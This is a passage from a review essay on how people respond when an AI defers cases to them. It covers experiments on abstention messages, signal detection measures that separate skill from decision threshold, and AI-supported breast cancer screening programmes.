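Compared with no message, an incorrect prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. Bondi and colleagues attribute this difference to people and the model struggling with the same photographs. Without seeing a prediction, participants correctly classified 66.3% of the images that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction could change few minds. More people disagreed with it when it was wrong, so its prediction could mislead more of them.

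This kind of overlap makes double counting possible. Participants' ratings of how likely an animal was to be present also correlated weakly with the model's scores (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). Someone who half sees a shape in the grass and then reads that the AI predicts an animal may feel she has two reasons to say yes, though both come from the same shape. The prediction also influenced participants more when they were unsure, raising agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points among low-confidence answers and by 4.5 among high-confidence ones.

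Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found in *Human-AI Collaboration* that telling people an AI had passed images on to them made no detectable difference. They asked 196 people to label 20 distorted photographs each, choosing from 16 categories such as bear or boat. One group knew that an AI was labelling some images and passing on the rest. A second group got images from the same passed-on pool but wasn't told about the AI. A third group, also not told about the AI, got images drawn at random from the whole test set.

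The three groups were right 84.5%, 83.7% and 67.1% of the time. The third group saw different images, so the large gain over it has little to do with how people react to an AI. The AI had handed over the images on which it expected people to do better than it would, and it would have labelled only 60% of those correctly. Together, the AI and the people who knew about it were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone, so learning to defer worked as intended in this case.

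Only the comparison between the first two groups is relevant to the change in judgment, and those groups differed by less than one percentage point. But with roughly 65 people in each group, the margin of error is about four points in either direction, so the study could have missed a benefit as large as the 3.5 points that Bondi and colleagues found.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. Both groups with delegated images rated their self-efficacy at about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 for the group with random images. But participants gave these ratings after labelling. Labelling 20 images that suit them probably makes people feel more capable, so good performance may have raised their confidence rather than the other way round.

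### When an abstention looks like a negative result

The word "deferral" also covers systems that only advise. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes such systems as allocating information rather than authority. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied clinicians whose AI adviser sometimes withheld part of its advice.

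The 259 clinicians, from hospitals in nine US states, decided how they would treat patients based on records and X-rays from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every case required three separate decisions. The clinicians worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI showed 125 of them a score for all three conditions. The other 134 saw a note in place of some of the scores, saying that the model was deferring to them.

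The researchers chose which scores to withhold by comparing the AI's output with the known diagnoses. They withheld all the wrong scores and a few correct ones. No hospital could do this with a new patient, but it let them study how clinicians react to an abstention without also testing how well a system selects the cases on which to abstain.

The paper's 2026 revision, whose figures differ from those in the 2025 abstract, gives these results for the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

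| | No AI | AI output shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatments back to their level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments, which were as common when the AI abstained as when it gave bad advice. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that, for these patients, leaving an illness untreated may be more harmful than giving an unneeded treatment.

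They offer two explanations. The first is that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI found no sign of the condition. If so, they did it even though everyone in this group had to pick the correct meaning of a deferral from three options before going on. The options were that the AI had predicted the patient didn't have the condition, that it had predicted the patient did, or that it might have predicted either and wasn't showing its prediction. The second explanation is availability bias, the tendency to think something more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia may think less about pneumonia.

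The first explanation does not fit the results perfectly. If clinicians had only become stricter about what counts as pneumonia, they should have missed more needed treatments and given fewer unneeded ones, but unneeded treatments stayed at about 40%. Some of the damage may therefore come from clinicians becoming worse at telling which patients have a condition. The estimates are too imprecise to settle this, since the 95% confidence interval for unneeded treatments under abstention runs from 19% to 68%.

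The design also has gaps. Nobody saw two scores and a blank space without the note, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the note from that of the scores around it. Every clinician also started with the cases that had no AI. A group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether people also miss more treatments as they get further into a survey.

Experience with AI may offer some protection. When the AI abstained, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but by only 2 among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues call this comparison exploratory and did not test it for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men, either of which might account for the difference. They were more likely to be physicians too, but that probably doesn't explain it,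 since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Clinicians also found the cases slightly harder when the AI abstained. On a scale from 1 ("not at all difficult") to 4, their ratings averaged 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all the scores and 1.27 with abstentions. Some of them may have read the note as "this is hard", as the wildlife participants apparently did, but the note didn't make them more accurate than they were without AI. All three averages are very low for clinicians who got more than a third of these decisions wrong.

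### Expecting a mixed queue

An expert who reads a routed case must also have some idea of what else is in the queue, and she may be wrong. Pesenti and colleagues studied this by asking people to classify pictures of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. All 226 participants knew that an AI had selected their 150 images as ones a human should decide. Half of the galaxies were smooth in one group, 90% in another, and 10% in a third. The researchers drew the images for all three groups from the same two pools, so differences between the groups in accuracy on smooth galaxies, for example, cannot come from harder pictures.

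A deferral system could realistically send experts a set of cases in which 90% are of one type. When Pesenti and colleagues removed most of one type of galaxy from the training data, that type's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the three methods, and to 67% under the third.

People did worse on whichever type of galaxy made up most of their queue. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced group, but 62% when most of the galaxies were smooth. For non-smooth galaxies, the reported averages imply a similar fall, from about 78% to about 65%. Because most images were of the type people did worse on, accuracy over the whole queue fell from 75% to about 65% in both skewed groups.

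That is the opposite of what Bayes's rule implies. Someone who realises that nearly all her galaxies are smooth should lean towards "smooth" in doubtful cases, which would make her more accurate on the common type and less accurate on the rare one. Studies of visual search usually find that pattern. For example, airport screeners miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mixture and distrusted their own answers when one type kept coming up. Psychologists have seen students do the same on multiple-choice exams, growing uneasy after answering "B" several times in a row and changing a correct answer. The averages fit this idea fairly well. If people in the 90% smooth queue had judged each image as the balanced group did, they would have answered "smooth" about 67% of the time, but they did so about 57% of the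 time, closer to an even split.

The researchers' further evidence is weaker. In the skewed groups, when participants switched from one answer to the other, the switch was more likely to be wrong if it followed a long run of identical answers. But part of this pattern would appear even if people judged every image independently. A long run usually consists of the common answer, so the switch that ends it is usually to the rare answer, which is wrong most of the time when only one image in ten is of that type.

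The effect was also present from the start, and accuracy didn't change noticeably between the first 50 images and the last 50. If people were reacting to an unexpected run of smooth galaxies, though, they might have become more uneasy as it went on. They may instead have compared each galaxy with the ones just before it, so that a slightly uneven galaxy looked structured after several very smooth ones. Under either explanation, participants never learned whether their answers were right, which would have made a mistaken belief about the queue hard to correct. Experts who eventually learn the outcomes of their cases might do better.

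### Why the results differ

Deferral notes improved accuracy in the wildlife experiment, made no clear difference with the distorted photographs and came with more missed treatments among clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues attribute the contrast with Bondi and colleagues' wildlife results mainly to the number of outputs the AI gives. Participants answered a single question about each wildlife photograph, so when the AI deferred without a prediction, they had only the photograph to go on. The clinicians still had the AI's scores for the patient's other conditions and had to interpret an incomplete set.

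The AI also deferred for a different reason in each study. The wildlife model deferred when it was unsure, so it was sensible for people to slow down. Hemmer and colleagues' AI gave people the images they were good at, so extra effort may have helped less. In the hospital cases, the AI withheld its score because it was almost always wrong about them. A clinician who knew this could have taken the missing score as a hint that the case was misleading, but the instructions didn't explain why it was missing.

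The wording of the deferral message also varied. Bondi and colleagues' participants read "AI model deferred", which describes something the software did. The clinicians read "the model defers to you", which is closer to a polite handover. The galaxy participants learned that the AI had found it "safer/better to involve a human decision maker", which gives a reason. None of these messages included how often deferred cases are positive, the figure a rational expert would most want. Since no experiment compared two wordings of the same deferral, nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

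The clinicians were the only large group of professionals and the ones who did worse with the note, but they also had a different task and a different kind of AI, so expertise may not be the reason. Bondi and colleagues gave their survey to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images, and both were more accurate with the deferral note. Two people are too few to show that expertise makes no difference, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their findings will carry over to other data or levels of skill.

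The experiments also used different baselines. Only Jabbour and colleagues compared the same people before and after they had an AI, which is what a developer who has experts' unassisted decisions needs. Bondi and colleagues compared messages within a single AI system, and Pesenti and colleagues compared one deferred queue with another. Hemmer and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of knowing about deferral, because their second group worked on deferred images without knowing they were deferred. But that group was small, and the participants weren't experts.

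None of the four experiments reproduced the screening example, where positive cases are rare and professionals see only the cases the AI has not cleared. The researchers chose the wildlife photographs so that half contained an animal. The clinicians kept all of their patients, so they had no reason to think that the AI had already removed the healthy ones. These experiments do not show whether professionals give too much or too little weight to the fact that an AI has sent them a case.

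## How can a moved threshold be told from a change in skill?

A radiologist who starts working with an AI may find more disease because she notices more in the images, or only because she calls more of them suspicious. In the second case, her false alarms also increase. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, uses the rates of correct detections and false alarms to measure skill and threshold separately.

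### Two overlapping distributions

In the experiment in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants acted as quality inspectors who used the length of vertical bars in pictures to decide whether to reject a product. The researchers drew the lengths from two normal distributions, or bell curves, one for intact products and one for faulty ones. Suppose the faulty products have longer bars on average. The curves overlap, so some intact products have longer bars than some faulty ones, and no inspector can be right every time. She can only choose a length above which to reject the product.

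The theory applies to a radiologist in the same way. Each scan gives her some evidence of disease, and on average ill patients' scans give more. She calls a patient positive when the evidence exceeds her threshold. Her hit rate, H, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of ill patients she calls positive. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of healthy patients she calls positive.

Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the point halfway between those averages. If both curves are normal and equally wide,

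d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reader with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A positive c means she demands strong evidence before saying yes, and a negative c means she says yes readily. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0.

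### One reader, two kinds of change

The following figures are invented. The last two columns assume that 10% of patients are ill and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which is scored as 1.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Total error | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 11.0% | 0.49 |
| With AI, criterion moves | 88% | 18% | 2.09 | −0.13 | 17.4% | 0.40 |
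| With AI, skill improves | 88% | 10% | 2.46 | 0.05 | 10.2% | 0.33 |

In the second row, the reader finds more disease than she did alone, but her d′ has hardly changed. She could have gotten the same results without AI by calling more of the doubtful scans positive, and the hospital could reverse the change by asking her to be stricter. She could not reach the third row just by changing how strict she is, because there she finds the extra disease without any extra false alarms.

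Her c also falls in the third row, even though she raises no more false alarms than before. This is because c measures the distance between her threshold and the midpoint of the two curves, and that midpoint shifted when the curve for ill patients moved away from the curve for healthy ones. A small change in c alongside a large change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a reader has relaxed her standards.

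*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which tested how an AI model judges damaged buildings, counts a change as a pure criterion shift if d′ moves by no more than 0.10 and c moves by more than 0.10. The second row meets both conditions, with d′ moving by 0.03 and c by 0.35.

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians worked with an AI adviser that sometimes abstained. If needed treatments count as hits and unneeded ones as false alarms, their d′ was 0.75 without AI and 0.43 when the AI abstained, while c rose by only 0.13. On these averages, the clinicians mostly became worse at telling which patients needed treatment, rather than moving their threshold. But the estimates are imprecise, and averages over many people can mislead, as discussed below.

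### The best criterion depends on prevalence and costs

A reader should say yes when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. With two normal curves of equal width, this puts the best criterion at

c* = (1/d′) · ln [ (healthy patients / ill patients) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

For the unassisted reader, the first ratio is 9 and the second is 1/20, so c* is −0.38. Her threshold of 0.22 was too strict, and working with the AI moved it most of the way to c*. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, c* would be 1.03. At that threshold she would make the fewest errors, about 6.5%, but find only half of the cases of disease.

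The formula also shows how far a sensible reader should move her criterion when a case is routed to her. In the earlier screening example, routing multiplied the odds of disease by 3.3, which lowers c* by 0.56 for a reader with a d′ of 2.12. Fear of being sued can also move her criterion, because it makes one kind of mistake worse for her. We can't tell from a change in c which of these caused it.

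### What a count of errors does to a deferral model

The reader's total error rises from 11% to 17.4% when her criterion moves, because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by nine to one. But if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, she is doing a better job. The move is an improvement whenever a miss is more than 9 times as harmful.

Suppose an AI working alone finds 60% of the disease with 10% false alarms, for a total error of 13%. The reader's error before launch is 11%, so the developer defers these cases to her. After launch her error rises to 17.4%, and a model retrained to minimise plain error gives the cases back to the AI, which raises the cost per case from 0.40 to 0.89. Her error rose because she had usefully changed her criterion, but the retraining treats the rise as a loss of skill. The AI that replaces her misses twice as many ill patients as she did even before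 launch.

A moved threshold can also be mistaken for a gain in skill. *FearCaut-Qwen* points out that a lower criterion can raise accuracy when most cases in a test are positive, even if discrimination stays the same or gets worse. If 60% of patients were ill, the reader's shift would reduce her total error from 16% to 14.4%.

A developer can weight misses more heavily in the learning-to-defer loss. This gives the change in the reader's loss the right sign but doesn't predict the change. With the right weights but only unassisted data, she would expect the reader's loss to be 0.49 per case. The cases would then go to an AI with a loss of 0.45, although the reader's actual loss would have been 0.40.

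### A separate criterion for each verdict

Many aids flag or clear each case, and a reader can then use one criterion for flagged cases and another for cleared ones. Suppose an aid flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and its mistakes are independent of the reader's. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by 4.5, and a clearance divides them by 8. The reader with a d′ of 2.12 should lower her criterion by 0.71 after a flag and raise it by 0.98 after a clearance.

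People seem to move their threshold in the right direction when an aid advises them, but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this a "sluggish contingent cutoff" strategy and traces the idea to Robinson and Sorkin (1985). *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* shows some sign that the threshold depends on the aid's output. Its 20 participants searched for cancers, and their threshold was highest on trials without computer-aided detection, lower when the computer's output was incorrect and lowest when it was correct.

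A reader can look more skilled than she is if she loosens her criterion on scans the aid flags and tightens it on scans the aid clears. Suppose she moves it by 0.35 in each direction, which is at most half the best adjustment. She gets 88% hits and 18% false alarms on flagged scans, and 69% hits and 5% false alarms on cleared ones. Her d′ is about 2.1 on both kinds of scan, the same as before. Over all scans, however, she gets 86% hits and 7.6% false alarms, for a d′ of 2.5. The improvement comes entirely from the aid's information, since she sees no more in the images than she did before.

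In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) say that one advantage of signal detection theory is that its measures apply equally to a human, a machine or the two together. But an analyst has to decide which of them to measure. To learn whether the reader has changed, the analyst should calculate d′ separately for flagged and cleared scans.

The aid and the reader often make errors on the same cases. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) therefore modelled an operator and an alarm as two noisy channels that are partly correlated, as in a cockpit or a power-plant control room. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm alone the best mix of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the operator and alarm together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how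 the operator responds. Developers make the same mistake when they tune an AI alone and add a human afterwards.

### Complying with alarms and trusting silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls the response to an alarm compliance and the response to its absence reliance. For example, one driver may brake whenever her car's collision alarm sounds yet still check the road carefully when it is silent, while another may ignore most alarms but stop looking when there are none. Reliance usually has the broader meaning of moving toward an AI's output, so "trust in silence" is a clearer term for Meyer's narrower sense.

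Both are easy to express as changes in the criterion, provided that the same people also judge cases without the aid:

compliance = c without the aid − c after an alarm

trust in silence = c when the aid is silent − c without the aid

Each is 0.35 for the reader with contingent criteria. A sensible person complies more when alarms are usually right and trusts silence more when the aid rarely misses anything, but people do this only in part. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports that students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was but kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment.

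Deferral can remove the radiologist's choice of whether to trust the AI when it flags nothing. When a triage system clears low-risk scans without human review, the hospital has already made that choice for her. She can still comply too much or too little with the AI on the scans she receives.

Field data usually don't show how experts would have judged without the aid. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans from a hospital system that was introducing an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it did not. If most scans contain no clot, the radiologists and the AI would agree on nearly all the unflagged scans even if neither saw the other's answers, so the higher figure doesn't show that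 the radiologists trusted the AI more when it flagged nothing.

The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. These rates alone don't show whether the radiologists became more compliant or the AI's positive findings became more reliable.

### Looking for the AI's mistakes

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee an AI, where the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. A hit is such an output that the overseer catches, and a false alarm is a sound output that she objects to. An expert who is good at finding disease could still be poor at finding the AI's errors if the same images mislead them both.

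*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so a low criterion means accepting advice readily. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 18% of cases the AI is right and the person is wrong, and in 8% the person is right and the AI is wrong, so she should lean towards accepting the advice. If she were more accurate than the AI, she should lean towards her own answer.

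### Experiments that report both numbers

Few studies of AI assistance report both d′ and c. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports both for 290 people in the UK who solved word puzzles, judging whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some had no help, and others had AI assistance that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explicit recommendation.

The three groups that received recommendations had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the group without AI. Differences between the groups in d′ and overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed the change in criterion. A fourth group, which could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation, had a criterion only 0.09 lower than the group without AI, which could be chance.

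Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task. Each person solved only 20 puzzles, half of them for practice. The reported criterion combines puzzles where the AI recommended yes with puzzles where it recommended no, so participants' thresholds may have moved much further on each kind than the average suggests.

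*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared novices with certified airport screeners, who were much better at detecting weapons to begin with. A diagnostic aid improved detection among the novices but produced no measurable improvement among the screeners. The aid also changed response bias, meaning the criterion, with no sign of a difference between the two groups. The screeners' training therefore did not keep their criterion fixed.

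### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

Yes-or-no answers alone don't show whether a radiologist has changed her estimate of the chance of disease or has changed how high that chance must be before she acts. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, and to both give a probability for each possible condition and say whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

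In the researchers' model, a radiologist recommends follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. The radiologists' answers implied that a false positive was typically half as harmful as a false negative, which puts the threshold at a 33% chance of disease.

The radiologists read X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues scored their assessments against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. It also made them slightly slower, so they don't appear to have used the AI to save effort.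 Clinical history, which the AI never had, improved their accuracy.

To find out why the AI didn't help, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = b · log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d · log(odds from her own reading)

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the AI's prediction is among ill patients than among healthy ones. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's own, a radiologist who used it perfectly would have b = d = 1. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 for the AI's evidence and d = 0.88 for the radiologist's own judgment. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and then sees a prediction that is ten times as common among ill patients. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should raise her estimate to 71%. With the estimated weights, she raises it to 35%.

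Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the whole result, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up with a better estimate. But the radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, which cancelled out the benefit they got when it was confident that a condition was absent. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and expects the AI to give a 60% chance of an uncommon condition. A prediction of 30% should then reassure her, even though it would look like evidence of disease if she had not seen the X-ray. When predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while the correct calculation would have lowered them.

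A radiologist can also make worse decisions because she combines two sources of information badly, even if she sees as much as before and still acts at the same 33% threshold. In a table of hits and false alarms, this could be mistaken for lost skill.

In their study of how people react to AI, Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide each case. Even when they treated a missed diagnosis as extremely harmful, their best policy for one common finding sent only about half of the cases to a radiologist, mostly without showing her the AI's prediction. But they calculated human performance from an experiment in which the AI had not selected the cases. They acknowledge that selecting cases this way could change how difficult radiologists expect a case to be, and leave that for future work. Their policy therefore has the same weakness as other deferral models, because it assumes that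 radiologists judge a case the same way whether or not the AI selected it.

### What can distort d′ and c

The formulas assume that evidence varies as much among ill patients as among healthy ones. An analyst can check this by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at several thresholds, a curve called an ROC. If she converts both rates with z, equal variation produces a straight line with a slope of 1. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, found that straight lines fitted real data well but their slopes varied.

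Suppose the evidence is 1.5 times as spread out among ill patients as among healthy ones. If the reader who starts at 80% hits and 10% false alarms relaxes her threshold until she has 18% false alarms, she now gets 86% hits. Her calculated d′ falls from 2.12 to 2.00, enough to fail the 0.10 rule, even though only her threshold moved. Asking readers for a confidence rating or a probability, as Agarwal and colleagues did, lets researchers draw the whole curve of hits against false alarms from one set of readings.

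Pooling readers is riskier. Imagine a department in which everyone has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0. After an AI arrives, half of the readers become stricter, with a c of 0.5, and half more lenient, with a c of −0.5, while everyone's d′ stays the same. The department's average rates are now 83% hits and 17% false alarms, which give a d′ of 1.88 and a c of 0. An analyst would report a loss of skill and no change in criterion, although every reader's criterion moved and no one lost skill. Such differences between readers are realistic, since Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the embolisms the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The analyst should calculate d′ and c for each reader before averaging, or use a statistical model that allows readers to differ.

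But individual readers may see very few positive cases. A reader who finds all ten of her ill patients has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, making her rate 10.5/11, or 95%. If she had missed one patient, the corrected rate would be 86% and her d′ would be 0.6 lower, a larger difference than the whole improvement in skill in the invented example.

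Suppose a hospital has the reader's judgments on 100 ill and 900 healthy patients from before launch, and on the same numbers of different patients from afterwards. The 95% margin of error on the change in d′ is still about 0.45. The margin on the change in c is half as wide, because the formula for c divides by two and the formula for d′ does not. The hospital could therefore detect the reader's criterion shift of 0.35, but could not rule out that her skill had also changed by about as much.

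## How do radiologists read mammograms that an AI has sorted?

Breast screening programmes now use AI to sort the mammograms of hundreds of thousands of women, and the results show some signs of how radiologists react to the sorting.

Germany's programme uses double reading, as European guidelines recommend. Two radiologists independently judge each woman's mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. If either suspects cancer, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, estimate that without AI, about 111 of every 1,000 women reach the conference, 38 return for tests and 6 turn out to have cancer. The conference dismisses about two suspicions in three,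 so if radiologists flag exams more readily, it may have much more work without recalling many more women.

Some women with a negative result are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening. These interval cancers are the best available evidence of what a programme missed, but counting them takes two or three years.

### Where the AI comes in

An AI can enter this process at four points. It can clear low-risk exams so that no radiologist reads them. It can determine whether one or two radiologists read an exam. It can show a risk score and mark suspicious areas while the radiologist reads. Or it can show nothing until she has called an exam normal, and then warn her if its score is high.

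The radiologist knows different things while she reads the images, depending on which of these arrangements the programme uses. If the AI clears low-risk exams, she knows the rest are riskier than average. If she is the only reader, she may know that no colleague will catch what she misses. If the AI warns her only after her first look, she starts without hints, but she knows a warning may come, which could make her less afraid of missing something. Most programmes combine several of these arrangements.

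### What happened in live screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists, who chose when to use the AI. In Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues put the exams of 31,301 women through both ordinary double reading and a process in which the AI cleared low-risk exams. Denmark's Capital Region introduced AI into its routine screening programme.

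| | What the AI did | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose one or two readers, showed scores and marks | 5.0 → 6.4 | 2.0% → 2.2% | −44% |
| PRAIM | Tagged normal exams, warned after a negative reading | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% | Not assessed |
| Córdoba | Cleared low-risk exams, supported readers on the rest | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% | −64% |
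| Denmark | Supported readers | 7.0 → 8.2 | Down by a fifth | −34% |

The MASAI figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, except for the recall figures, which come from *Augmentation or erosion?* and cover the first 80,033 women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the Córdoba results, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports the Danish ones.

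Detection rose by 16% to 29% in all four. Recall rose in two, barely changed in one and fell sharply in the other, so the AI did not simply make radiologists everywhere quicker to suspect cancer.

### Sweden: a shift by design

In the MASAI trial, software sent low- and intermediate-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. The radiologists also saw the software's output. The trial's designers wanted this to cause a performative shift, which Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* as an intended "beneficial bias", with fewer false alarms on low-risk exams and fewer misses on high-risk ones.

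The workload saving is little evidence of how carefully radiologists read the exams. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams went to a single reader. That alone would cut the number of readings by 45%, almost exactly the saving in the table, even if each reading took as long as before.

The interval cancers are more informative. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group after two years of follow-up. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, but the trial established that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. If the radiologists had become careless overall, interval cancers should have risen. The radiologists could still have missed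 more cancers on low-risk exams if they caught enough additional cancers on high-risk exams to compensate.

### Germany: choosing when to use the AI

In PRAIM, the AI tagged 57% of exams as normal, and the radiologist could see the tag in her worklist before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5% of exams, a "safety net" warning appeared only if she called the exam normal. It showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

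Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal, 30 seconds on exams with neither tag nor warning, and 99 seconds on safety-net exams. A normal tag may make people look less closely, but images with nothing suspicious in them are also quicker to read without a tag. Eisemann and colleagues could not time the readings done without the AI, so they could not tell whether the tag itself shortened readings.

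The radiologists' choice of software is better evidence that the AI changed their behaviour. Some read all of their normal-tagged exams in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched partly because the AI viewer initially lacked a useful zoom function and the consensus conference ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software. But this meant that radiologists read some exams in the control group already knowing that the AI had not tagged them as normal, so those readings were not unassisted.

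Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave more weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and how the AI had tagged them. Before this correction, the recall rate was 4.4% in the AI group and 3.8% in the control group. Afterwards, the AI group's rate was slightly lower than the control group's.

In the raw counts, 5.2% of exams tagged normal went to a consensus conference in the AI group, compared with 5.1% in the control group. Among all other exams, the figures were 23% and 18%. Accepted safety-net warnings can explain only about one of those five extra percentage points. If the rest arose because the AI group had more readers who flag a lot of exams, those readers would presumably have flagged more of the normal-tagged exams too. The pattern suggests that radiologists who saw the tags became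 more suspicious of exams not tagged normal, though this comparison lacks the researchers' correction.

There is also weak evidence of the opposite risk, that a normal tag may lead some readers to overlook cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal (13 per 100,000), while those in the control group found 25 among 107,164 (23 per 100,000). But the gap is close to what chance could produce, and again the two groups had different readers. Interval cancers would help to settle the question, and the researchers planned to examine them after two to three years of follow-up.

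### Spain: the same women read both ways

The Córdoba study avoids the problem of comparing different women because each exam went through both strategies, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software. In the AI strategy, low-risk exams were counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the others with AI support.

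Radiologists recalled 5.5% of women under the AI strategy and 4.8% under ordinary reading, a relative increase of about 15%. Ordinary readers could recall any woman, but radiologists in the AI strategy could recall only women whose exams the AI had not cleared. On those exams, they must therefore have recalled at least 15% more women than ordinary readers did. In PRAIM, about a sixth of all recalls came from exams tagged normal. If the same was true of ordinary reading in Córdoba, the increase on the remaining exams was more than a third.

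This is a change in judgment on the same cases, which the German totals could not show. The radiologists may have recalled more women because the AI pointed out things they would have missed, or because they knew the low-risk exams had been removed and became more suspicious of the rest. The study also cannot compare interval cancers as MASAI did, because every woman had the benefit of both strategies.

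### Better marks or changed reading?

Each of these programmes changed several things at once. A mark can show a radiologist a lesion she would otherwise have overlooked. A score can change how much evidence she demands, and a normal tag can change how long she looks. The number of cancers a programme detects combines all these effects. Even a randomised trial such as MASAI can only show that the combination works better than ordinary reading, unless it has groups that get the marks without the triage and the triage without the marks.

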